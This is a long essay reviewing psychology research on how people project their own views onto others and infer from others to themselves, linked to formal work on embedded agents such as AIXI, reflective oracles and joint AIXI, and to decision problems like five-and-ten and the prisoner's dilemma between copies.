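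A student might reasonably trust her own answer more than one on a screen, since she knows that hers is honest. This explanation is less convincing when there are many other people. In another experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich board study and imagined meeting 20 of its participants, all of whom had agreed to wear the board. Those who would have agreed themselves estimated that 67 percent of students had done so, and those who would have refused estimated 52 percent. With a uniform prior, the answers should have been 95.7 and 91.3 percent. The students may have doubted that 20 out of 20 would agree, but that wouldn't explain why their own choice made a difference of 15 points instead of about 4.

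People are cautious about small samples even when other people's behaviour isn't involved. When Krueger and Clement asked 97 people about an urn and told them to imagine drawing one blue chip, three-quarters still estimated that half the chips were blue, although the correct answer was two-thirds. So most people learn nothing from a single chip, even though they infer a lot about other people from themselves alone.

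Warning people about projection doesn't seem to help much. In a third experiment, 122 students estimated how many people would agree with each of 40 statements about personality. Without any help, students who agreed with a statement gave estimates about 13 points higher than those who disagreed. Among students who received a warning about projection and the right answer after each estimate, the gap was 9 points, but this reduction was not reliable.

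The same experiment shows why projection can still be worthwhile. The students' estimates correlated only weakly with the real percentages (0.07), and even that correlation disappeared once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers. Most people are in the majority on most questions, so their own answers are a useful guide to everyone else's. But projection misled the students with unusual opinions, who projected just as much as those with common ones.

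### Starting from oneself

People might overweight their own view because they begin with it. *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people estimate how things look to someone else by starting with how things look to themselves. They then adjust in steps, checking after each one whether the result is plausible, and stop as soon as it is. Someone who starts at 90 percent and finds anything from 40 to 65 percent plausible will stop near 65. People's estimates will therefore tend to be too close to their own view.

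In one test, 61 people tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and then estimated what percentage of people could tell them apart without being told. The average estimate was 64.8 percent, but the true figure was 50 percent, the same as guessing. When the researchers offered a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate answer, the average estimate fell to 54.4 percent, as expected if people who try harder take more steps away from their own perspective.

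Time pressure had the opposite effect. Participants read that a man had loved or hated a comedian's show, then heard him leave a message on a friend's answering machine saying that you had to see the comedian to believe how hilarious he was. They judged whether the friend, who didn't know what the man really thought, would take this as sarcasm. When they had only three seconds to answer, they expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66 percent of messages when the man had hated the show and 28 percent when he had loved it. With unlimited time, the figures were 50 and 45 percent.

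The psychologist Van Boven and his colleagues describe a similar process for emotions. To predict how a friend would feel about singing in front of a crowd, a woman first predicts how she would feel, then adjusts for how they differ. If she misjudges her own nerves, she will probably misjudge her friend's too.

In *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* (2013), Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell report that participants took longer to judge another person's attitudes the more those judgments differed from their own attitudes, but only when the other person was similar to them. They concluded that people start from themselves and adjust when they think about similar others, but not dissimilar ones.

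Hutcherson (2019), in *Applying the DDM*, offers a simpler explanation. A man who is unsure whether he likes lettuce will sometimes say yes and sometimes no, and he will be slow each time because the choice is hard. If he chooses once for himself and once for somebody else, his answers will sometimes differ just because he is inconsistent. His answers would therefore tend to be slower when they differed, even if he made no adjustment. Hutcherson and her colleagues found the usual pattern of response times in choices about food. But for most participants, a model in which they used the other person's preferences from the outset fitted better than one in which they started with their own.

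This makes response times weak evidence for adjustment, but it doesn't settle whether people adjust. *Model comparison to dual-process accounts*, an appendix to that work, acknowledges that psychologists have described adjustment too loosely for anyone to be sure which model to test. Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023), in *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others varying in similarity*, defend the account and extend it to people the participants already know. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, however, reports no evidence that people move steadily in one direction from a starting point, even in ordinary numerical estimates.

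The results on time pressure and prizes are harder to explain by inconsistency. People rely on their own view more when they are hurried and less when a prize gives them a reason to try. These results don't show that people move away from their own view in steps, since a hurried person might give her own view on some questions and think properly about the others.

Relying on oneself can also be sensible for a reasoner with limited time. *A Rational Perspective on Anchoring-and-Adjustment* argues that stopping early can be the best use of limited computation. Suppose each adjustment halves the remaining error but takes enough effort that it is worthwhile only if it removes at least one point of error. Someone who starts 40 points out gains 20 points from the first adjustment and 10 from the second. The sixth would gain her only about 0.6 of a point, so she should stop after five and accept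 the small bias that remains.

### Dissimilar others

A person who projected equally onto everybody would often be wrong. Joachim Krueger and Joanna Zeiger found in 1993 that people projected too much when estimating the opinions of the general population or their own sex, but not when judging the opposite sex. This fits Tamir and Mitchell's result for similar others. Two studies in *Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* repeated Tamir and Mitchell's method and replicated their result, but a third found the same response times for someone whom participants saw as dissimilar. The paper suggests that people project when they know little about somebody, whether or not that person seems like them.

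Predictions about AI are an extreme case. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants expected a generative AI system to make choices like a human's, and like their own in particular. The researchers' model could not account for the results without including this second tendency. Such a system learns from human writing, so it is reasonable to expect it to resemble people in general to some degree, but it is much less clear why its choices should resemble a particular participant's.

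Projection isn't universal, though. The 73 people in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) alternated between making choices and predicting someone else's. The preferences shown in their own choices barely correlated with those they attributed to the other person. A sample of this size could miss a weak tendency to project, but not a strong one. *We Readily Anchor Upon Others* found that when people judge a stranger, they can also start from someone close to them, such as a friend who is more like the stranger than they are, although they find it easier to start from themselves.

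People can also project without thinking of others as similar to themselves. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* reports that people's own preferences help them learn both in tasks that involve another person and in tasks that don't. If people generally expect to find what they like, some of their projection may have little to do with how they think about other minds. We can use Dawes's calculation to work out how much weight people should give their own case, but not what they are thinking when they give it that weight.

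### A stranger's report

In 2009, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested the opposite inference, from others to oneself, by asking women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and read his profile. Others saw only how much another woman, a student at the same university, had enjoyed her date with him. Women who had only the other woman's rating made errors about half as large. Most of the women still thought a photograph and profile would help them predict a future date better. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's assessment of their personality, produced similar results.

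So people can learn about their own future feelings from someone else's, but they would rather imagine the experience for themselves. The AIXI-like woman could also use the ratings, since her enjoyment is a reward and she could discover that the ratings predicted it, but she would have to go on several dates first. Gilbert's participants could use a single rating immediately, presumably because they assumed that the other woman was like them.

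This assumption isn't always safe. A vegetarian, for example, can learn little from a stranger's praise of a steakhouse. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* describes an ideal learner who infers what other people like from what they choose, then gives more weight to those whose preferences resemble her own. Gilbert's participants knew little about the other woman's tastes, so they had some reason to want the profile, but they were wrong about which information would help them more.

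Krueger and Clement also checked whether hearing about others changed what people thought they would do. Of those who first read that 20 students had agreed to wear the sandwich board, 43 percent said they would wear it too, compared with 31 percent of those who decided before reading this. The difference could be due to chance, although a study of this size could also have missed a real effect. The students should have treated the unanimous agreement of 20 strangers as evidence about how they would behave in the same situation.

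### Other people's misfortunes

Neil Weinstein asked 258 American students in 1980 how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. They thought good things were more likely to happen to them and bad things less likely. On average, they put their chance of developing a drinking problem about 58 percent below their classmates'. Unlike the young children who exempt themselves from dying, these students accepted that the misfortune could happen to them.

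In a second study, Weinstein had students list what made each event more or less likely for them. Other students who read these lists became less optimistic about themselves but were still optimistic. They had apparently been thinking of their own reasons for being safe without considering that their classmates had reasons too.

Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that comparisons like Weinstein's can show optimism where there is none. Imagine a disease that 5 people in 100 will get, and suppose that all 100 know whether they will be among them. They compare their own risk with the average on a scale from −3 to 3. The 95 who will stay healthy correctly choose −1, because their risk of zero is a little below the average of 5 percent. The other five choose 3, the highest answer available. The average is

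$$\frac{95\times(-1)+5\times 3}{100}=-0.8$$

which looks like optimism although nobody has made a mistake. If the scale had allowed them to give their exact risks, the differences from the average would have cancelled out.

This problem affects rare misfortunes most, and Weinstein's list included many of them. It should also make people look pessimistic about rare good events, and researchers have found that they do. Justin Kruger and Jeremy Burrus (2004) explain both results by proposing that people think about their own chances without comparing them with anyone else's. On that view, the apparent optimism was largely a failure to consider other people.

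A better test is to give people information about others and see whether they apply it to themselves. In 2011, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own chances of suffering various misfortunes, told them the average risk for people like them, and asked again. People moved their estimates towards the average, so they treated other people's misfortunes as evidence about themselves. They moved further when the news was good, meaning that the average risk was lower than their first estimate. Punit Shah and colleagues did not dispute that people moved their estimates, but argued in 2016 that the method can produce this asymmetry even when people have no bias towards good news.

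People are less willing to apply what they know about others to their own conduct. In a 2000 study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, students expected 56 percent of their peers to buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale, but 83 percent predicted that they would buy one themselves. Only 43 percent did. The students would have predicted their own behaviour more accurately if they had expected to behave like other students. In further experiments, people readily used figures on how others had behaved to predict someone else's behaviour, but were reluctant to use them to predict their own.

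The charity sale resembles AIXI's problem more than the speed dates do, because it involves a choice rather than something that happens to the person choosing. AIXI plans as if it will choose well, and Epley and Dunning's students predicted that they would choose generously. But the students could have consulted the figures, and they presumably knew afterwards whether they had bought a flower.

### Free will for oneself

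The students may have seen their own purchase as something to decide and other people's as something to predict. Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested this idea in four experiments in 2010. Participants thought their own past and future choices were harder to predict in advance than their peers'. They saw more possible paths in their own future, bad ones as well as good, so they weren't just flattering themselves. They also thought that intentions and desires would determine their own actions more than other people's, and that personality and history mattered more for others.

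Of the findings about adults, this one is closest to the structure of AIXI, which treats everyone else as part of a program and its own choices as the result of maximising. It also fits the judgments of the Stanford students who refused to wear the sandwich board and thought that agreeing revealed more about a person than refusing did.

But the human difference is one of degree, and some of it is reasonable. A woman knows about the job in Toronto that she considered and turned down, but she may know only one of her roommate's plans, so she can name more possible paths for herself. Predicting her own choice while she is still making it also differs from predicting her roommate's, because she can change her mind in response to the prediction. People can also treat their own future choices as predictable in order to control them, as did the rickshaw drivers in Chennai who chose payments for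 staying sober.

### Choosing as a sign of what others will choose

Projection has a strange consequence when two people face the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) used a version in which each player gets 75 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 25 and the defector gets 85. Defecting therefore earns 10 more points against a cooperator and 5 more against a defector.

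Shafir and Tversky found that 3 percent of students cooperated when told that the other player had defected, and 16 percent when told that the other player had cooperated. When students were told nothing about the other player's choice, 37 percent cooperated. This is odd because the other player must have either defected or cooperated, and in either case most of these students would have defected if they had known.

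The pattern makes sense if people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's. With the uniform prior from Dawes's argument, a player who cooperates should think there is a 2/3 chance that the other does too, and a player who defects should put it at 1/3. The expected scores are then

$$\text{cooperate: } \tfrac{2}{3}\times 75+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 25\approx 58.3\qquad \text{defect: } \tfrac{1}{3}\times 85+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 30\approx 48.3$$

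and cooperating looks better. Once a player knows what the other has done, her own choice can't be evidence about it, and the reason to cooperate disappears. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason in the first place, since her choice has no effect on the other player's. The same dispute arises for formal agents that meet exact copies of themselves.

Shafir and Tversky called the students' reasoning "quasi-magical", meaning that the students acted as if their choice could influence the other player's, even though they knew it couldn't. They also suggested that players who don't know the other's choice think about what would be best for the pair, while those who do know it think only about what is best for themselves. The figures alone don't show whether players reasoned this way or treated their own choice as evidence of the other player's.

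An earlier experiment by George Quattrone and Tversky (1984) is more direct. Students imagined supporting one of two parties in an election. Some read that the result would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers, and others that it would depend on voters who supported neither. One vote would make the same tiny difference in both cases. But the first group was more willing to vote, and more inclined to expect their party to do well if they themselves voted. They seem to have reasoned that if they voted, people like them would too.

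The election was imaginary, and a sense of duty towards one's party could have added to the effect. But the result suggests that some people use their own choice as a sign of what similar people will choose, even before making it.

### Both directions in one task

Researchers have usually studied two processes separately: using one's own preferences to predict another person's, and being influenced by that person. *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder* measures both in the same people. Participants first chose how to divide points between themselves and a partner. They then predicted a new partner's choices, learning each time whether they were right, and finally made more choices of their own. The researchers compared models with both processes, only one, or neither. The model with both best described the 53 people without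 borderline personality disorder. The 50 people with the disorder mostly kept their own preferences separate from what they learned about their partner.

Becoming more generous after meeting a generous partner isn't the same as learning something about oneself from him, so this is better evidence of influence than of inference. The evidence of inference comes from the women who used a stranger's rating and the people who revised their estimates of their own risks after hearing the average. Adults therefore infer in both directions, but they give more weight to information about themselves. They give their own answer more than twice the weight of a stranger's when they estimate what people think, and they make too little use of information about strangers when they predict their own feelings and conduct. A likely reason for both is that people know their own reasons and intentions in detail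 but only the outcomes of other people's, and they treat the more detailed information as better evidence.

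## Formal agents that model themselves

When Gilbert's participants used a stranger's rating to predict how much they would enjoy a date, they treated themselves and the stranger as people of the same kind. AIXI cannot treat its own thinking as the same kind of thing as another agent's, because none of the worlds it considers contains its own thinking. Researchers have since designed formal agents that are part of the worlds they consider. Nearly all of these agents have unlimited computing power, so whether a reasoner with a brain's memory and speed could model itself this way is a separate question.

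### A player inside the game

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the problem with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold a model of the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. AIXI is an agent like Alexei.

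Emmy's game is real life, so she is inside the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world and cannot store a detailed model of all of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything else, so the world can damage her, and she can study and improve herself. She also has no fixed input and output channels, especially if the world contains copies of her.

AIXI's method fails for Emmy for two reasons. First, AIXI starts with a list of complete worlds and discards those that don't match its observations. Emmy cannot store even one complete world, so the true one is never on her list, and the proofs that AIXI will learn to predict well don't apply to her. Second, AIXI compares actions by feeding each one into its programs for those worlds and comparing the results. Emmy can't do this because her action is itself a fact about the world she is reasoning about, and she will take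 only one of her options.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this last difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. Emmy can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and she cares only about money. Suppose she knows herself so well that she is certain she will take the $5. She might try to work out what the $10 note would bring her by averaging the results over all the worlds in which she takes it. But to do that she would have to divide by the total probability of those worlds, which she believes is zero.

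An agent that reasons by proof can take $5 when it could have taken $10. Suppose it looks for a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If such a proof existed, the agent would take the $5. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" would then be true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. So what the agent is trying to prove would be true if it had a proof. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, one can prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and an agent with enough time finds it and takes the $5.

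Making the agent slightly unsure of itself often doesn't help. Suppose Emmy nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits. She would expect going right to end badly because it would mean she was malfunctioning, so she would keep going left for a reason unrelated to the paths.

People take the $10 without difficulty, perhaps partly because they treat a choice as open while they are making it, as Pronin and Kugler's participants did when they saw more possible paths in their own futures than in other people's. That habit looks Cartesian, but an agent that knows itself well may need something like it to choose.

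### Reasoning about equals

An agent that is part of its world may meet other agents as powerful as itself. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use the game of matching pennies to show why such agents have trouble predicting each other. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that always do the same thing in the same situation, and each knows the other's code. If the first will choose heads, the second can predict this and choose tails. But then the first can predict that and choose tails as well. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's code, each simulation starts another, and neither player ever finishes.

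Fallenstein and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. A program can query the oracle about whether the probability that a given program will output 1 is greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

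The random answers prevent paradoxes. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would then always output 0. Always answering no would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that threshold either answer is allowed.

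An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and the agent scores these as 1 and 0.75. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}=\frac{0.75-1+1}{2}=0.375$$

where u is the score of each action. It asks whether this program outputs 1 more than half the time, hears no, and takes action 0. The method still works when the payoffs depend on other agents who are asking the oracle about this one. In matching pennies, the only consistent answers make both players choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

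AIXI becomes reflective AIXI if its hypotheses include programs that can consult the oracle. It is then no more powerful than the worlds it considers, so one of them can contain it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this an excellent approach and note that a computer could approximate at least one such oracle with a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers.

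These agents don't have to start from an equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who has often seen her opponent choose rock may sensibly choose paper, even though the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and two colleagues, explains that the players eventually come close to an equilibrium if each gave some probability to the truth at the start. But it acknowledges that the theory needs every player to use the same oracle, which is hard to justify. For example, two people walking towards each other in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right, and either is an equilibrium. If they consulted different oracles, one might keep left while the other kept right, and they would collide. Real people use customs and glances to avoid this, though not always successfully.

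### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every future step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an alternative, Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as about the world. It picks the best action for the present step and predicts what it will do afterwards.

The difference matters for the man who deletes his ex-girlfriend's number before a party. Suppose keeping the number is worth 1 point to him if he behaves sensibly, while messaging her at midnight costs him 10. An agent that assumes it will choose well keeps the number and expects 1 point. An agent that predicts a 60 percent chance of sending the message expects

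$$0.4\times 1+0.6\times(-10)=-5.6$$

and deletes it.

As Wyeth and Hutter point out, however, Self-AIXI treats itself and the world as independent. Learning that it is impulsive gives it no reason to think that anyone else is. Their own design, joint AIXI, removes this independence. AIXI's programs read its actions and print what happens next, whereas joint AIXI's programs print the actions as well. Each hypothesis therefore has to explain what the agent does along with what it sees. To judge an action $a_t$, joint AIXI works out how probable each next percept $e_t$ (an observation and a reward) is, given the history $h$ and that action:

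$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}$$

Here $\xi_U$ is Solomonoff's weighted mixture of programs. It gives every sequence a positive probability, so joint AIXI avoids the division by zero that stopped Emmy.

Joint AIXI's own actions change the weights it gives to programs. Suppose one program has the agent and the machine beside it both pull the left lever, and another with equal weight has both pull the right. If joint AIXI pulls the left lever, it discards the second program and expects the other machine to pull left too. It therefore uses its own choice as evidence about others, which Dawes recommended and AIXI never does. But it still plans as if it will choose well at every later step, so it would keep the telephone number.

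Joint AIXI is also not among its own hypotheses, because no program can compute what it does. Its actions might therefore follow a pattern that none of its programs produces. To allow for this, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the agent's actions to confuse it. In their test world, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. A person would spot this rule in a few rounds, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match. The probability it assigns to the whole run of matching rewards falls towards zero. AIXI passes this test because the copying rule is one of its programs and keeps a fixed share of the weight whatever the actions are.

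The result changes if joint AIXI rescales its probabilities to add up to one. The probabilities in Solomonoff's mixture can add up to less than that. If joint AIXI gives 0.6 to seeing a light and 0.3 to seeing darkness, for example, it can divide both by 0.9 to get 2/3 and 1/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this rescaling, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any computable world that involves no chance, even if an opponent chooses its actions. They doubt that this holds for worlds that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the confusing sequences for itself, either.

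The rescaling has a drawback they don't discuss. It removes the 0.1 shortfall in probability, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the agent's estimate that it is about to die. The version of joint AIXI with the better guarantee therefore assigns zero probability to its own death.

### Universes with similar agents in them

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The oracles allow the true universe to be one of the hypotheses. When it is, the agent's predictions come to match what happens, and two such agents can predict each other correctly even though each is also predicting the other's predictions.

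These agents also have a reason to expect others to resemble them. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits of code, describing a second, quite different agent would take another 1,000, but describing a near-copy might take only 50, enough to list the differences. The agent gives more weight to simpler universes, so it favours universes that contain similar agents even before it has met anyone. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this always creates some connection between what the agent knows about itself and what it expects of the world. They don't prove that the connection is strong, though, and the agent still has to learn how similar a particular stranger is.

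The table compares AIXI with the four designs.

| Agent | What its hypotheses describe | Is its choice evidence about others? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | How the world responds to its actions | No | Cannot consider a world that contains it |
| Reflective-oracle agents | Worlds with equally powerful agents | No | All agents must share an oracle |
| Self-AIXI | The world and its own behaviour, separately | No | Learns nothing about others from itself |
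| Joint AIXI | Its actions and percepts together | Yes | Is not among its own hypotheses |
| Embedded universal agents | Universes that contain it | Yes | Need unlimited computing power |

### The prisoner's dilemma between near-copies

Meulemans and colleagues discuss a prisoner's dilemma in which two identical copies of an AI agent play each other. The scores from Shafir and Tversky's experiment show what happens as the copies become less exact. Each player gets 75 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 85 while the cooperator gets 25. If s is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, the expected scores are

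$$\text{cooperate: } 75s+25(1-s)=25+50s\qquad \text{defect: } 30s+85(1-s)=85-55s$$

Cooperating is better when s, the probability that both players make the same choice, is greater than 4/7, or about 57 percent. Exact copies always match, so cooperating scores 75 points and defecting scores 30. With near-copies that match 90 percent of the time, cooperating scores 70 on average and defecting scores 35.5. If the other player matches only half the time, defecting is better, with an average of 57.5 points against 50 for cooperating.

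An agent can also learn whether it is facing a near-copy. Suppose it thinks the other player is equally likely to be a near-copy that makes the same choice 95 percent of the time or an unrelated agent that does so half the time. It puts the chance of a match at 72.5 percent and cooperates. If the choices then differ, the odds that the other player is a near-copy fall from even to 1 to 10, and the chance of a match falls to about 54 percent. The agent should defect in the next round if it cares only about that round.

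This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, so it always recommends defecting here. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues describe reason causally, so two of them would defect against each other even if they were exact copies. An agent can therefore regard itself as part of the world without treating its choice as evidence of what its copy will do.

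The evidential argument also weakens as self-knowledge improves. An agent that is already sure it will cooperate learns nothing new about its copy by cooperating. The same is largely true of someone who knows from long experience that she always cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues cite work by Al-Nowaihi and Dhami, who propose evidential reasoning as a better description of how people decide. Such reasoning could be one reason Shafir and Tversky's students cooperated more when they didn't know the other player's choice.

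### Having one's own code and running it

A human brain could not run any of these agents, but people might still show that a limited reasoner can include itself among the things it predicts. The argument is that a limited reasoner cannot simulate itself completely and must treat something as its own choice, but it can keep a rough model of agents in general, including itself, with little computation. If people use such a model, limited resources don't force a reasoner to be Cartesian.

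A program can contain its own source code, as one of the readers of Bensinger's essay pointed out. The trick works in English too. Consider this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out all of it. A program can use the same method to obtain its own code and then reason about it, so a finite thing can describe itself completely without paradox.

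A program cannot run its own code to the end before it answers. Suppose it answers after 1,000 steps, some of which it spends simulating itself step by step. Simulating a step takes at least one step, so a full simulation would use all 1,000 and leave none for starting it or using the result. The simulated program would also have to run a simulation, and so on without end. Even if the program had a prediction of what it would do, it could make that prediction false by doing the opposite.

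The premise is therefore true, but it applies only to complete simulation and doesn't rule out shortcuts. A program that doubles whole numbers can work out that its next answer will be even without calculating that answer. A man can foresee that he will order a third drink without simulating his neurons.

The limit also applies to things other than the self. Nobody can fully simulate a neighbour's brain or next week's weather, but people predict both with rough models. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, prove that an agent simulated inside its world has less capacity than that world, however large the agent is. Such an agent has to leave out detail everywhere, which gives it no particular reason to leave itself out.

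### Inputs that inform and inputs that alter

To choose, an agent needs some boundary between its inputs and its outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues show that an agent can have such a boundary while being part of its world. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. If the agent is a block of cells, the rest of the grid can affect it only through the ring of cells around it, so the ring serves as its input. If everything that reaches the inside of the block counts as input, the block behaves like an ordinary agent with limited information about its surroundings.

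A Cartesian agent has a boundary and also assumes that its inputs can inform it but not change how it reasons. AIXI's inputs, for example, add to its evidence and never change how it uses that evidence. A reasoner can have a boundary without making this assumption. In the Game of Life, a signal from the ring can give the block information, but it can also change the cells that do the reasoning. Similarly, seeing a wine bottle mostly gives a person information, while drinking the wine alters how she thinks.

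The split also only needs to cover the present choice. When the man deletes the number at eight o'clock, he treats that decision as open and his decision at midnight as something to predict. The five-and-ten problem is a reason to leave the eight o'clock decision open, but not the midnight one. So this premise is also true, but it supports only a very mild form of Cartesianism.

### One rough model for many people

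A shared model saves memory. Suppose a woman knows 100 people, and a useful description of each takes 1,000 bits. Separate descriptions would take 100,000 bits. If 900 bits of each description are the same, she can store those once and add 100 bits for each person, for a total of 10,900 bits. Adding herself takes another 100 bits. A reasoner that left itself out of the shared model would need a separate model of its own responses to wine, illness and lack of sleep, and could learn it only from its own experience.

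A shared model may help her more by reducing the evidence she needs than by saving memory. She can be drunk only so many times, but she can observe many other drunk people and use the shared model to apply what she learns to herself. However, a shared model is wrong about anyone unusual. Krueger and Clement's students with rare opinions made this kind of error, since they projected onto others as much as everyone else did.

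The least certain step is how far people use one model for both themselves and others. Children's results on false-belief tasks suggest a single model, and Sharot's participants applied other people's risks to themselves, but Epley and Dunning's students were reluctant to predict their own behaviour from other people's. People seem to combine a shared model with a lot of private detail about themselves, and they sometimes give that detail too much weight.

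This is enough for the argument, which needs only one kind of bounded reasoner that can include itself. Other bounded reasoners may not. AIXItl, for example, also has limited memory and time, but it considers no worlds in which its own reasoning changes.

### Harmless beginnings or no Cartesian beginning

Hutter and Wyeth find reason for hope about AIXI in the human case. Hutter points out that belief in souls did people little harm, and Wyeth adds that dualists eventually discovered neuroscience. Wyeth suggests that evolution fixed the problems of being a physical thing, though not very thoroughly, and that small changes to AIXI might do the same. One of the specialists Bensinger consulted made the related point that children start with an egocentric view of the world and slowly learn that a third-person view is more useful.

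The toddlers who overlooked their own weight on the trolley's mat are the best evidence for this reading, since most children soon stop making that mistake. But those children are learning about their bodies, and nobody has shown that children first treat their own thinking as something the world cannot change and later learn that it can.

Wyeth's repair to AIXI is an attempt to show how such learning might work. Standard AIXI remembers what it did and treats this as what it chose. The repaired agent ignores that record and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step, given what it had observed. It then compares this with what its camera shows it doing. For example, engineers might stimulate part of its hardware, without damaging it, and make its arm move left when it would have chosen right. From such cases, the agent can learn which kinds of interference override its choices and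 infer that an anvil would do so permanently. It still cannot believe that its choices depend on its hardware, but it learns to protect the hardware.

This would answer the anvil problem for an agent whose recalculations are always correct. A real machine would have to recalculate with the same circuits the engineers were disturbing, just as a drunk woman has to judge her own sobriety with an impaired brain. She can use a breathalyser, but only because she accepts that her own judgement may be wrong.

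Bensinger holds that humans were never Cartesian in the sense that matters. Even people who expect a light at the end of the tunnel, he writes, "have death in our hypothesis space". In the comments under his essay, he adds that people form roughly accurate models of how drugs, food and injuries will affect their minds, which AIXI could not do with any amount of data. The Chennai drivers who chose payments for staying sober support his view, because some were apparently planning around their own worse judgment later in the day. People who follow a hospital's advice not to sign documents, even though they feel clear-headed, also support it. The interviews about a dead grandmother support it less, because they concern somebody else's mind.

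The evidence from adults favours Bensinger's reading. But his reading is hard to refute, because he can attribute any failure to ignorance or carelessness. It would count against him if people who knew how something affects other people's thinking, and saw clear evidence that it was affecting their own, still could not take the possibility seriously. Van Dongen's sleep-deprived volunteers underestimated their own decline, but they might have accepted it if someone had shown them their test scores.

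### Pain, parents, language and ancestors

People have help in reaching this understanding, so they are not a fair comparison for a lone agent that has to learn everything from its own observations. Pain is one source of help, and Wyeth notes that engineers could give AIXI a similar signal through sensors in a robot body, without telling it which parts of the world are its body. But alcohol, carbon monoxide and lack of sleep can impair thinking without causing pain, so pain doesn't explain why people take precautions against them.

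Parents help children survive their own mistakes, as Adolph's experimenters did when they caught infants who stepped off a ledge. Wyeth's engineers would do the same for his agent by disturbing its hardware gently before letting it near anything dangerous. People can also tell children things they couldn't learn by watching. A girl who has never had an anaesthetic can ask her aunt what it was like, and the aunt can say that she remembers nothing between the mask and the recovery room. AIXI could predict every word of the aunt's answer, but it could not conclude that its own reasoning might stop for two hours.

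No individual can learn from its own death, but natural selection can make a population more cautious. Suppose a cautious type and a reckless type start in equal numbers, and the reckless leave 1 percent fewer descendants in each generation. After 500 generations, the reckless have $0.99^{500}$ times as many descendants as the cautious, or about 7 for every 1,000. A child may therefore be born wary of dangers that killed people in earlier generations, whereas AIXI's caution depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. A designer could compensate by giving more weight to programs that stop when the anvil lands, but no choice of weights would add a program in which a dent changes how AIXI decides.
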